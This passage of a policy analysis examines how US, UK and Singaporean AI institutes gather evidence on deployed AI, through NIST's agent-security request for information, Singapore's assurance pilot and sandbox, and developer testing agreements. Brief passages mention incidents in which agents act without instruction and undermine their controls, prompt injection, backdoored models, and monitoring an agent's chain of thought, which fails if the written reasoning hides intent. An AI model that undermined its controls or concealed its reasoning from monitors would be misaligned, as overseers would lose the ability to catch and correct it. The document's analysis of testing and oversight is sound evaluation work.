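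Nearly all the trade associations wanted any guidance to be voluntary. NIST could hardly have offered anything else, but their preference makes more sense given what happens to voluntary standards later. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. A deployer that ignored the request for information could therefore still have to meet the resulting standard under its insurance policy.

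### What NIST published from the comments

NIST published its summary on 18 May 2026, ten weeks after the deadline. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to help with implementation, provide ways to share information, and promote standards.

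Few security vendors would likely disagree with any of this. The finding on adoption is the most useful for policy but also needs the most caution. CAISI had asked directly whether security threats were a barrier, and a company that had installed its agents without much trouble had little reason to write in.

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research and evaluations. One later document shows how hard it is to trace a comment's influence. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told CAISI that existing federal guidance on security incidents doesn't fit a case where an agent has permission to act and causes harm anyway. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov's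 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the practices to the White House's AI Action Plan and a workshop in May, with feedback from a consortium task group on agents that was not among the six NIST announced that month. The comments may also have helped, since the practices look like a response to them. The practices are for developers who are training and evaluating frontier models, so a bank that runs a finished agent would have to adapt them.

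### The April listening sessions

CAISI planned a set of virtual workshops for April 2026 to find out what stops organisations in healthcare, financial services and education from adopting AI. According to NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, an organisation that wanted to take part had to email a description, no longer than one page, of the barriers it faced in one or more common uses of AI. Places were limited, and CAISI said that it aimed for a "reasonable range" of people from each field but gave no criteria for choosing them. MeriTalk reported that CAISI extended the deadline from 20 March to 31 March.

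In principle, this suits deployers much better than the consortium does. One page takes a morning to write, and the notice does not mention a contract. CAISI particularly wanted people who buy, evaluate and integrate AI systems, so the ward manager could have attended instead of the lawyer.

CAISI also asked for concrete examples of success and failure, with the circumstances that made the difference. This is a good request, because comparing two cases can reveal more than either case alone. If two hospitals buy the same tool for summarising patients' notes, and one keeps it while the other gives up after three months, the explanation must lie in something other than the model, perhaps the age of the records system or the time nurses had for checking. An institute with a dozen such pairs would have a fair idea of what to include in a test.

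The theme of the sessions, however, is barriers to adoption, which makes every failure look like an obstacle to remove. A school that tried an essay-marking tool, found it unfair to some pupils and dropped it made a good decision, and it would be unfortunate to record its experience as a barrier.

NIST does not appear to have published anything from the sessions, including a summary, a list of participants or confirmation that they took place. NIST's page, last updated on 9 April, still lists applicants' submissions as under review. The wider project continued. In May a CAISI official, Stevie Bergman, said that work on adoption in the same three sectors would use a "community engagement tool", according to GovCIO Media.

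NIST has reported on comparable events before. After a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, it posted the main themes under the heading "What We Heard". After CAISI held three workshops for practitioners in 2025 on monitoring AI after deployment, NIST published a full report that combined the findings with those of a literature review. A similar account of the April sessions would take little work, and hospitals that were not selected could read what the others had said.

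### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore names more of its contributors. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees and promotes the country's digital industries, launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) says that more than 50 organisations gave feedback or contributions, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Salesforce and the bank DBS. The new version includes more than ten case studies from companies such as the bank OCBC, the property developer CDL, PwC, Tencent and Workday, and from GovTech, the government's technology agency.

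A deployer can learn more from a named bank's account of its agent than from a statement that respondents widely agreed. But IMDA does not say which organisation prompted which change to the framework. It presents the case studies as demonstrations of how to apply the framework, which suggests that they illustrate the advice more than they shaped it. A company asked for a demonstration is also unlikely to offer its worst deployment. A list of the changes, with the reason for each, would show how much the case studies shaped the advice.

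On the same day, IMDA also announced a white paper that bases its advice more directly on evidence. Google and three Singaporean agencies wrote it from their own tests, begun in August 2025, of how agents that operate a computer behave in practice. Readers at least know who ran the tests, but the advice comes partly from a company that sells the technology.

### The failures that stay silent

All of these exercises depend on volunteers, and the companies with the most to report may be the least willing to take part. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this can distort the results.

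Suppose 100 companies each deploy an AI agent, and 20 of the deployments fail. Half of the 80 successful companies answer the institute's call, which makes 40. Only a tenth of the 20 failing companies do, which makes 2. The institute hears from 42 companies, and the failure rate it sees is

2 ÷ 42 ≈ 4.8%

when the true rate is 20%.

More responses would not help. With 10,000 deployments and the same response rates, the institute would hear from 4,200 companies and still see a failure rate of 4.8%. It could correct the figure if it knew that successful companies were five times as likely to answer. It would then count each reported failure five times, giving 10 failures for every 40 successes, or a failure rate of 20%. But to learn that ratio, it would need information about the companies that did not answer. This could come from a random sample of deployers, if nearly all of them answered,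 or from incident reports that the law protects or requires.

A list of things that go wrong will also have gaps, though officials may argue that a few good examples are enough for one. If five of the 20 failures have the same cause, and each of those five companies has an independent one in ten chance of coming forward, the chance that the institute hears about the cause is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

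Selection can also make matters look worse than they are. A company that sells protection for agents has an incentive to emphasise their dangers, and a call for "barriers" will attract organisations that have run into them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Responses to a public request like CAISI's could easily exaggerate the threats that vendors have products for and understate the failures that embarrass deployers.

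### Whether these rounds are too slow

Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a start-up that sells security for AI agents, complained in February that NIST had taken about two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, while generative AI developed in the meantime. He said NIST was now responding to agents with "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening" (RFIs are requests for information). PYMNTS's *Washington Moves to Set Rules for AI That Acts on Its Own* (2026) reports the complaint and adds that companies deploying agents were largely on their own while they waited. Phipps's employer presumably hopes to sell to those companies, but he has a point, because a bank that connected an agent to its payment system in January had to decide that month what the agent could do.

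CAISI was much quicker this time. It took comments for 60 days and published a summary of them 70 days later, a little over four months in total. But summarizing comments takes less time than writing guidelines.

TechNet urged patience, telling NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its members would have to comply with any mandate, so this position is unsurprising. The argument is also stronger than it first appears, even for voluntary guidance, because courts and insurers may hold companies to such guidance long after the technology has changed. A request for information gives people outside the industry a chance to object before that happens, and the public docket lets anyone check whether NIST listened to them.

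The argument for patience applies much less to tests than to standards, though, because a poor standard can stay in contracts for years, whereas a poor test would waste only a few weeks of CAISI's work. If M3AAWG's members keep finding agents with too much access, CAISI could give the agent in its replica office the same access within weeks and measure how much damage an attacker can do, without needing 930 comments or a consensus.

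## Testing live applications with their deployers

In February 2025 Singapore began a pilot in which outside firms tested AI applications that were already in use or close to it. A company has less control over which faults are revealed in such a test than when it answers a request for information, because the tester may find faults that the company didn't know about. The public bodies that ran the pilot never asked for the results, so they learned a good deal about how to test an application but very little about how often applications fail.

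### How the Global AI Assurance Pilot worked

IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. By May 2025 they had paired 17 deployers, including a hospital, an airport and several financial firms, with 16 specialist AI testing firms. Some pairs formed on their own, and the foundation matched the others. According to the foundation, about half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

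The pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or intended to go live, which excluded experiments.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing. Checking whether the company had followed its own procedures did not count.
- The tester had to examine the application as well as the model inside it.
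- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served the deployer's staff, and five served customers or the public. In 12 of the applications, a person took part in the workflow itself, while the other five involved people outside the immediate workflow. Fifteen applications summarised text, and 13 answered from documents they had retrieved. Only three used a model to direct the steps of an agent, so the pilot provides much more evidence about assistants than about agents.

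Five of the 17 "deployers" had built their applications for other businesses to use. A test at such a firm can show whether the product works, but it may miss faults that appear once a customer connects the product to its old software.

IMDA and the foundation said they wanted to know how deployers saw the risks, how testers designed and ran the tests, and what both had learned. They chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, especially since IMDA is a regulator. At least three deployers would not let the foundation publish their names. But the pilot's published findings include no failure rates, and readers cannot check whether the lessons follow from what the testers found.

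### Choosing a risk and a metric

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* divides the design of a test into four choices. The deployer and tester choose a risk to test for, a metric to measure it, a dataset to feed into the application, and an evaluator to judge the output.

Deployers decided which risks mattered most. Tests covered accuracy, including completeness and robustness, in fifteen applications. They covered breaches of the rules for an application's particular use in nine, content safety, such as offensive or dangerous answers, in nine, unfair bias in five, and security in only three. The order was different in the comments on CAISI's request, where many respondents ranked hidden instructions as the biggest threat. Most of the tested applications were internal tools that summarised or looked up information, so an attacker had fewer ways to reach them and less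 to gain.

Deployers know about risks in their setting that a general list would miss. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian utilities and public bodies, worried about answers that offend the country's religious and racial sensitivities. Checkmate, which runs a service that checks suspicious messages, worried that scammers would trick the service into labelling a fraud as genuine. But a deployer may give less weight to harms to other people. For example, a rejected job applicant has more reason to care about bias in a screening tool than the employer that bought it, but had no say in choosing the tool.

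Some pairs began with a long framework of possible risks and rated each one for the application. Others started with what the deployer and the people affected cared about. The foundation found that the second approach was often faster, though a company may later have to justify what it left out.

The metric can be as simple as the impact ratio, which the tester used for MIND Interview, a company that makes software for screening job candidates. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

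Free text is harder to score, and two metrics with the same name can measure different things. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports every statement in a summary, or only that the source contradicts none of them. If a medical report does not mention aspirin but the summary tells the patient to avoid it, the summary fails the first definition and passes the second. Averages can also mislead. A summary that gets nine out of ten facts right scores 90%, but a doctor can't use it if the wrong fact is the number of polyps in the patient's colon.

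### Where the test cases came from

Testers used four kinds of dataset, and many combined two or more.

| Kind of dataset | What the tester does | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Generates unusual but plausible inputs, without trying to attack the application | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of user for Changi Airport's chatbot and generated questions for each |
| Purpose-made data | Builds a fixed set of cases for one application from past records, live use or synthetic examples | 9 | SoftServe used old medical reports at Changi General Hospital |
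| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | Tries to make the application misbehave, by hand or with another model | 7 | Vulcan tried to extract confidential information from a manufacturer's internal chatbot |
| Standard benchmark | Gives the application a ready-made set of tasks and compares its answers with agreed ones | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety tests on a health chatbot |

Testers used benchmarks for risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic language. A benchmark cannot establish whether a chatbot has described a company's leave policy correctly, because the right answer is in the company's own files. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), which describes the health chatbot test, reports that fixed test sets could not capture how a real application is used. Resaro tested an anti-money laundering assistant in the pilot, and its *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing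 Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail tests for made-up answers depending on the system around it and how that system prompted it. AIDX and Resaro both sell tailored testing, so they benefit from this conclusion, but it agrees with the calculation for the contract assistant discussed earlier.

Most testers used a few hundred cases. An application that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent cases without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 cases could still mean a true failure rate of about 1%. That rate is tolerable for an internal helpdesk, but a hospital that handles 10,000 reports could have about 100 wrong ones.

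Rare failures take far more cases, as Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI pointed out in an essay included in the foundation's report. He put the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000 for each category of risk. This is too low. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of triggering the failure, the number needed is

ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100

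and 10,000 prompts would catch the failure only about 63% of the time. The correction strengthens his argument, which was that nobody can find rare failures by blind repetition and that testers should generate varied scenarios instead. Two of the pilot's testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, did run tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases.

### People, rules and AI judges

Human experts are the usual standard for marking the answers, but they are slow and expensive. Rule-based evaluators are ordinary programs that apply a fixed check, such as whether a figure in a summary matches the source. Statistical measures compare an answer with a reference text by counting shared words or estimating how close the meanings are. An AI judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that decides whether another model's answer meets a list of criteria. A smaller model trained for a single kind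 of judgement can sometimes do the same job at a lower cost.

AI judges and human reviewers were about equally common. The foundation's table lists 13 applications with an AI judge and 14 with human review, but its text reverses the two figures. Nine or ten applications used rules, five used statistical measures and four used smaller models.

PwC used an AI judge to test a Standard Chartered tool that drafted emails to wealthy clients for the bank's relationship managers to review. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank supplied 20 invented customer profiles with two draft emails for each, and the two firms then created more, including unusual cases. PwC turned the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should write, into a checklist. One item was whether a draft used promissory language, which could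 breach the bank's policy on investment advice. The AI judge checked each draft against the list and compared it with the customer data to find invented or contradictory statements. Human experts scored a subset of the drafts so that PwC could compare their marks with the judge's.

PwC tested robustness separately by generating several emails from the same data and measuring how similar they were. This shows whether the tool is consistent, but a tool that makes the same mistake every time would also score well. The checklist came from the tool's own instructions, so PwC could use it to find where the tool didn't follow them, but not where they omitted something important. The bank also ran the tool and sent PwC the output, so PwC had to trust that it had received every draft.

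The case study describes the AI judge as powerful and flexible, but does not report how often it agreed with the experts. Even a high agreement rate could mislead if most emails are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are faulty, and the judge flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 good ones. It would agree with the experts on 935 emails, or 93.5%, while missing a fifth of the faulty ones. A judge that approved every email would agree on 90%, because 900 of them are good.

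The judge in this example would report a fault rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%. The tester can correct for this if experts have marked enough emails to show that the judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good emails:

(0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10

The correction gives the right total, but it doesn't identify the 20 faulty emails that the judge passed. Those 20 would matter most if the bank wanted the tool to send emails without a human reading them first.

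In another essay in the foundation's report, Leigh Bates of PwC warned that an AI judge's reasoning is hard to audit and that the judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application. He said PwC had not seen this bias so far in the systems it assessed. He recommended that experts keep testing a smaller sample to make sure the judge is working.

### A hospital's summaries of medical reports

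Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracted the main facts and recommended when the patient should return for another examination. It used a version of Anthropic's Claude, and its recommendations were supposed to follow American guidelines on bowel cancer screening. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consultancy, tested it.

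The hospital worried that the application would get facts wrong or give advice that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to score the accuracy of the summaries. It hoped eventually to stop having a person verify every case, which would be reckless if the metric's scores did not match the doctors' judgments.

SoftServe first compared eight facts in each summary, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest, with facts that medical experts had confirmed. It then compared the application's recommendation with the experts'. It also wrote the guidelines as a program to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. None of this required an AI judge. The hospital only had to change its prompt slightly so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format.

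The two firms used about 100 anonymised reports and spent around 30 hours on the work. They kept the accuracy figures confidential but published the most interesting finding, that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, if the guidelines set the same follow-up interval for every polyp of 10 millimetres or more, an application that reads 15 millimetres as 12 still gives the correct advice. But if it makes the same error with a smaller polyp and reads 11 millimetres as 8, the patient may wait years too long for the next examination. A test of only the final recommendation would count the first case as a success and give no warning of the second.

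Extracting one fact at a time appeared to be much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, which gave the hospital a specific change to make. The test also showed that SoftServe's own checking program lacked rules for a few unusual cases.

One hundred reports are too few to justify removing the human check. Even a perfect score on all of them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. According to the case study, 100 documents cannot capture the variety in such reports, and 1,000 would be needed to predict accuracy in real use. A perfect score on 1,000 would lower the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.3%, but experts would have to label ten times as many reports.

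### An integrator's coding assistant

NCS, a technology services firm based in Singapore, took part as a deployer. It had built an assistant called Sunshine.Coder, which uses language models to refactor Java programs (reorganise their code without changing what they do). NCS serves clients across Asia and the Pacific, so a flaw its assistant regularly introduced could end up in many organisations' software.

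It chose to test the risk that refactored code would contain security holes or break coding standards. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Is AI-Refactored Code Safer and Smarter?* (2025), the tester, Parasoft, used its own product Jtest, which scans code for known types of weakness without running it. Jtest sorted the problems it found into three levels of severity, and the two firms compared the counts before and after refactoring.

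They tried the assistant on a mature batch-processing system and on a rough prototype of an online shop. They used two language models, one more advanced than the other, and two kinds of prompt. One was a standard instruction, and the other included the problems Jtest had found. Parasoft contributed less than one full-time person over eight weeks, and four NCS developers helped part-time.

The stronger model did better, and both models needed less guidance with the mature code than with the prototype. Including Jtest's findings in the prompt also improved the fixes, particularly in the prototype. The firms published no problem counts, so readers cannot tell how large the improvements were.

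The finding about prompts deserves some scepticism because Jtest both reported the faults to the assistant and checked the corrected code. The assistant was therefore bound to do well on the kinds of problem that Jtest looks for. A second scanner, or a security specialist who hadn't seen the first results, would have provided a fairer test. Parasoft also sells Jtest, so it had a commercial interest in the case study's recommendation to combine AI coding tools with scanners of this type, although the advice may well be right.

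Scanning the code without running it can also miss functional errors, since a refactored program can have fewer security holes but calculate the wrong invoice. NCS presumably has other tests for that, but the pilot didn't include them.

### What the tests cost and what got in the way

Many pairs of deployer and tester needed 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. Standard Chartered spent about 100 hours on its test and PwC spent about 520, together about 20 times as long as the hospital's test took. Using language models in the bank's test cost only a few hundred dollars. A small company could afford the computing, but not 620 hours of skilled work.

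The most common obstacle was test data. Participants in 13 of the 17 tests had trouble finding or generating cases that were realistic and also covered unusual situations and attacks. The hospital had old records, but experts had to relabel them before a program could use them. The foundation suggests that companies could later draw cases from live use, such as those where the person in the loop ignores or overrules the application. However, many applications do not keep detailed enough records, and companies may have to remove personal data before using them.

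Five pairs had difficulty with confidentiality, privacy or security, and five with the software connection the tester used to reach the application. Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. In four cases the tester couldn't see enough of the intermediate steps to find where an answer had gone wrong. In three, the application gave different answers to the same question, which made the results hard to repeat.

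Experts' time was also scarce. They had to help choose the risks, label the data, check the automated evaluators and interpret the results, and the foundation concluded that companies underestimate how much of this work is needed. Long internal risk reviews and contracts also delayed the start for Standard Chartered and PwC. A public body could spare future pairs some of this delay by providing a model contract, but it can do little about the limited time of experts such as doctors.

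### The Starter Kit

IMDA used the pilot to write a guide to testing applications, which it put out for consultation in May 2025 and published as version 1.0 in January 2026. More than 60 companies commented on it. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary and covers five risks:

- inaccurate or invented answers
- bias in decisions
- undesirable content
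- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get past an application's safeguards

Bias was not among the four risks in the consultation version.

A company that follows the guide first decides which risks apply and what score it will accept. It then tests the application's output and, where necessary, its components, much as SoftServe did at the hospital. It can test a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the whole application changes. IMDA recommends checking the components even when the answers are correct, because an application may answer correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. It also recommends repeating tests to see whether the results are stable.

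IMDA warns in the guide that AI judges can give different verdicts on different runs and may favour longer answers. It suggests using rules where the criteria are objective, and models trained for one kind of judgement where consistency matters more than flexibility. Human experts should still check a sample.

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. A small firm can manage tests of this size, but they are too small to establish that an application is safe. An application that answers 50 independent prompts correctly could still be wrong about 6% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours, but a tool that advises on medicine doses would need much stronger evidence.

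IMDA says that each organisation has to set its own pass mark, since a medical application needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. This is reasonable, but it means that customers learn little from a company's claim to have passed unless the company also publishes its pass mark and score.

The pilot's influence on the guide is easier to trace than the influence of comments on CAISI's work. IMDA names the pilot as a source, and its advice on components closely matches the foundation's lesson about testing the intermediate steps. The guide also repeats, with a citation, the pilot report's mistaken claim that 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The error probably did no harm, because IMDA also used the figure to argue that blind repetition is impractical, but it shows that a public body needs staff who check what its partners tell it,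 even when those partners have no motive to mislead.

### The permanent Sandbox

On 7 July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. IMDA added agents, data leaks and prompt injection to its scope (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*).

After a deployer applies, the foundation introduces it to possible testers. The deployer and tester agree the terms themselves and have up to three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires the case study to cover, among other things, the application's structure, the risks, the tests, the standard for a good result and the difficulties. The case study does not have to include the results, which remain confidential to the deployer and tester. IMDA was working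 towards paying part of the tester's fee, on conditions that would include testing in Singapore.

An application must also add something new to what IMDA and the foundation know. In July 2025 that could mean an agent, an untested industry or a type of risk that the pilot had not covered. This requirement directs public money towards learning and stops companies from using the Sandbox as a cheap testing service. But it might also exclude a second hospital with a similar tool for summarising reports, and an institute needs some repeat tests of that kind to learn how common the first hospital's faults are.

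By May 2026 the Sandbox had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot, because the 17 original applications and the 13 in the latest group add up to 30. If so, the Sandbox handled fewer applications in its first ten months than the pilot did in about four. The newer applications include a voicebot that trains medical students, a legal research tool, a chatbot that gives children early emotional support, and autonomous agents that help with accounting. With the agents, the programme has begun to fill the pilot's largest gap. The foundation also announced a scheme to accredit testers in May 2026.

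Three of the 13 deployers had also taken part in the pilot. Changi General Hospital brought a chatbot that advises junior doctors, NCS one for career guidance, and Fourtitude one for customer support. Each worked with a different tester than in the pilot. Their return is some evidence that deployers find the tests useful, but it could also mean that the foundation finds it easier to recruit companies it already knows.

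Pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. AIDX tested Fourtitude's customer service chatbot in the pilot, and Dynamo AI later tested one in the Sandbox. The second test could have shown whether the two testers agreed, but both sets of results are private, so outsiders can't compare them, and the chatbot may have changed between the tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) reports that Fourtitude and Dynamo AI learned that companies cannot simply copy safeguards from one setting to another.

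### When a regulator is the host

The Sandbox offers no regulatory approval. Other Singaporean regulators may observe, but participants can exclude them. A bank can therefore discover a serious fault, decide against fixing it and publish a case study that omits it and discusses the difficulty of finding test data. The tester would know about the fault, but its contract may prevent it from telling anyone.

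Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing. Firms in the scheme work with the regulator as they test AI they intend to use in real markets. If the FCA learns that an AI system is giving customers bad advice, it can fine the firm or restrict its business, as well as describe the problem in a guide. It also supervises many other firms whose systems may have the same fault.

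The same powers could make firms more careful about what they bring. A bank may submit the system it trusts most and withhold the one that worries it. Singapore's promise of confidentiality reduces this problem, but neither arrangement eliminates it, because both rely on volunteers. An institute without enforcement powers is well placed to offer confidentiality, and it could ask for the results and promise to publish only totals. IMDA and the foundation gave up more than they needed to by declining to see any results.

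A regulator's involvement does not guarantee an independent test. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has a scheme called AI Airlock. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped to shape the questions and advised on how to test, but the participating companies carried out all the tests and analysis. Singapore's rule that an outsider must do the testing is better in this respect. For an application that affects patients, the safest arrangement would be an outside tester who reports serious faults to both the hospital and a regulator.

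### Whether tested applications fail less often

The pilot and the Sandbox have shown that outside firms can test live applications in a few weeks at a moderate cost. Nobody measured whether the tested applications went on to cause fewer problems, and there was no comparison group of similar applications without an outside test. The companies had also volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average to begin with. Even if their applications failed less often, the testing might not be the reason.

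Measuring the effect of testing on serious failures would take many more applications than Singapore has tested. Suppose that 20% of untested applications have a serious failure within a year and that testing halves that rate. A trial would need about 200 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That would take decades at the Sandbox's current pace.

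Smaller errors are more frequent, so they are easier to study. Each pair could report how many important faults it found, how many the deployer fixed, and the application's error rate on fresh cases before the test and six months later. The foundation could publish the totals without naming anyone. Thirty applications would be enough to detect a large improvement, though some of it might come from better models rather than from the testing. To measure the effect of testing separately, the foundation could choose at random which applicants go first, and measure everyone's error rate just before the second group starts. The second group would serve as the comparison and would wait only three months.

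## Agreements with individual companies

When an institute wants something that only one company can provide, such as access to an unreleased model, it has to negotiate with that company alone. CAISI and AISI have announced such agreements mainly with developers, so the agreements cover models much better than they cover what happens when, for example, a bank installs one. A trial that Google ran with three Singaporean agencies came closer to covering deployment, because the agencies tried out Google's technology on public services.

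### What each side gives

The company gives the institute a model before its release, often with weaker safeguards, and time with employees who know how it works. Once a model is on sale, an institute can buy access like anyone else, but only to the public version, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do. An agreement that provided early access but not a version with weaker safeguards would therefore be of limited use.

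In return, the company gets test results and expertise that it can't easily hire. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge that only CAISI, AISI and the agencies they work with have. A company's biologists, for example, won't know what an intelligence service has learned about a particular group's attempts to make a weapon. The company can also tell cautious customers that a government has tested its model.

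The public announcements name the partners and the broad topics. They omit the terms that would matter most in a dispute:

- how many days before release the institute receives a model
- whether the company must submit every new model
- who decides whether to publish a result
- how much notice either side must give before it withdraws

When a company withholds a model, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its agreement or used a right the agreement gave it.

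### CAISI's agreements

The agreements that CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 provide for evaluations before release, assessments after release and joint research. Specialists from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and some testing can take place in classified settings. A classified test can draw on secret knowledge of, say, weaknesses in the power grid, but most of the company's engineers probably can't see the full result. CAISI also wants the government to learn about international competition in AI through the agreements, an aim that has little to do with whether a product is safe.

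CAISI said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but it did not name the partners or say which terms had changed. The partners are almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. However, Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* took the statement to refer to the three companies in the new agreements.

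The more than 40 completed evaluations include some of models that were still unreleased in May. CAISI gave no breakdown, so the total may include several evaluations of one model, and it is unclear how many took place after release. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month, which is respectable for its budget.

Outsiders have had less information since CAISI stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The story also reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. This turnover may affect what companies share, since an engineer is more likely to mention an embarrassing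 flaw to someone she has worked with for a year than to a stranger.

### The voluntary cyber tests of August 2026

The White House has added a second route to government testing in the United States. Trump's order of 2 June called for a framework to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks before their public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their August deadline and began talks on what to do next.

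The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News.

It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Neither reason applies to procedural matters, such as how long officials may keep a model, who receives the result and what happens if the result is alarming. If a test showed that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals would want to know before the model went on sale, but it is unclear whether anyone would tell them.

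### AISI's agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on tests of its most capable models since November 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum that extended the partnership from testing to research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agreement, lists three areas of research and says that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two sides will publish joint reports.

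One defence against hijacking is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. If a hijacked agent's reasoning mentions the attacker's hidden instruction, a monitoring program could stop the agent before it follows it. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is going to do, and a bank can run such a monitor only if its supplier lets it see the reasoning.

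Another area is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for the user. A lonely person might ask a chatbot to keep talking until three in the morning every night. The chatbot would pass an ordinary test because it did what he asked, but he would be exhausted and might stop seeing his friends.

In the third area, researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score and validate them, and sort them by qualities such as complexity and how representative they are. They hope to use the results to predict AI's long-term effects on the labour market.

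Microsoft announced agreements with AISI and CAISI together in May 2026. With AISI, it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards against them work, and how conversational AI interacts with people in "sensitive contexts". Microsoft doesn't define the phrase, but it could cover telling a chatbot about a debt or an illness.

Microsoft's work with CAISI focuses on adversarial testing, with shared datasets and procedures that other testers could repeat. It builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models. Those tools could help a deployer check a downloaded model for backdoors, one of the three risks in CAISI's request for information.

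### How much of this concerns AI in use

The table separates work on the models themselves from work that could show what happens after a company or a member of the public starts using them.

| Agreement | Work on the model | Work that could reveal problems in use |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before release, often with reduced safeguards | Assessment after release |
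| CAISI with Microsoft (research) | Methods for adversarial testing | Procedures that draw on Microsoft's experience of running AI products |
| AISI with Google DeepMind | Testing of the most capable models; monitoring of reasoning | Social and emotional effects; simulated work tasks |
| AISI with Microsoft | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Conversations in sensitive contexts |

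The right-hand column lists plans, and some of them may yield little. For example, assessment after release could mean repeating the earlier tests on the public version. That would show whether the safeguards work, but not what the model does when a bank connects it to 20-year-old software.

The research on conversations is more promising, because the harm may build up over weeks and a test of a few hundred prompts would not reveal it. Researchers would need either volunteers they could follow for months or records of real conversations. The developers have the records, but sharing them would raise serious privacy problems, and neither company promises in its announcement to share them. Isaac and Larter list "data" among the things Google DeepMind will share, but they don't say what kind.

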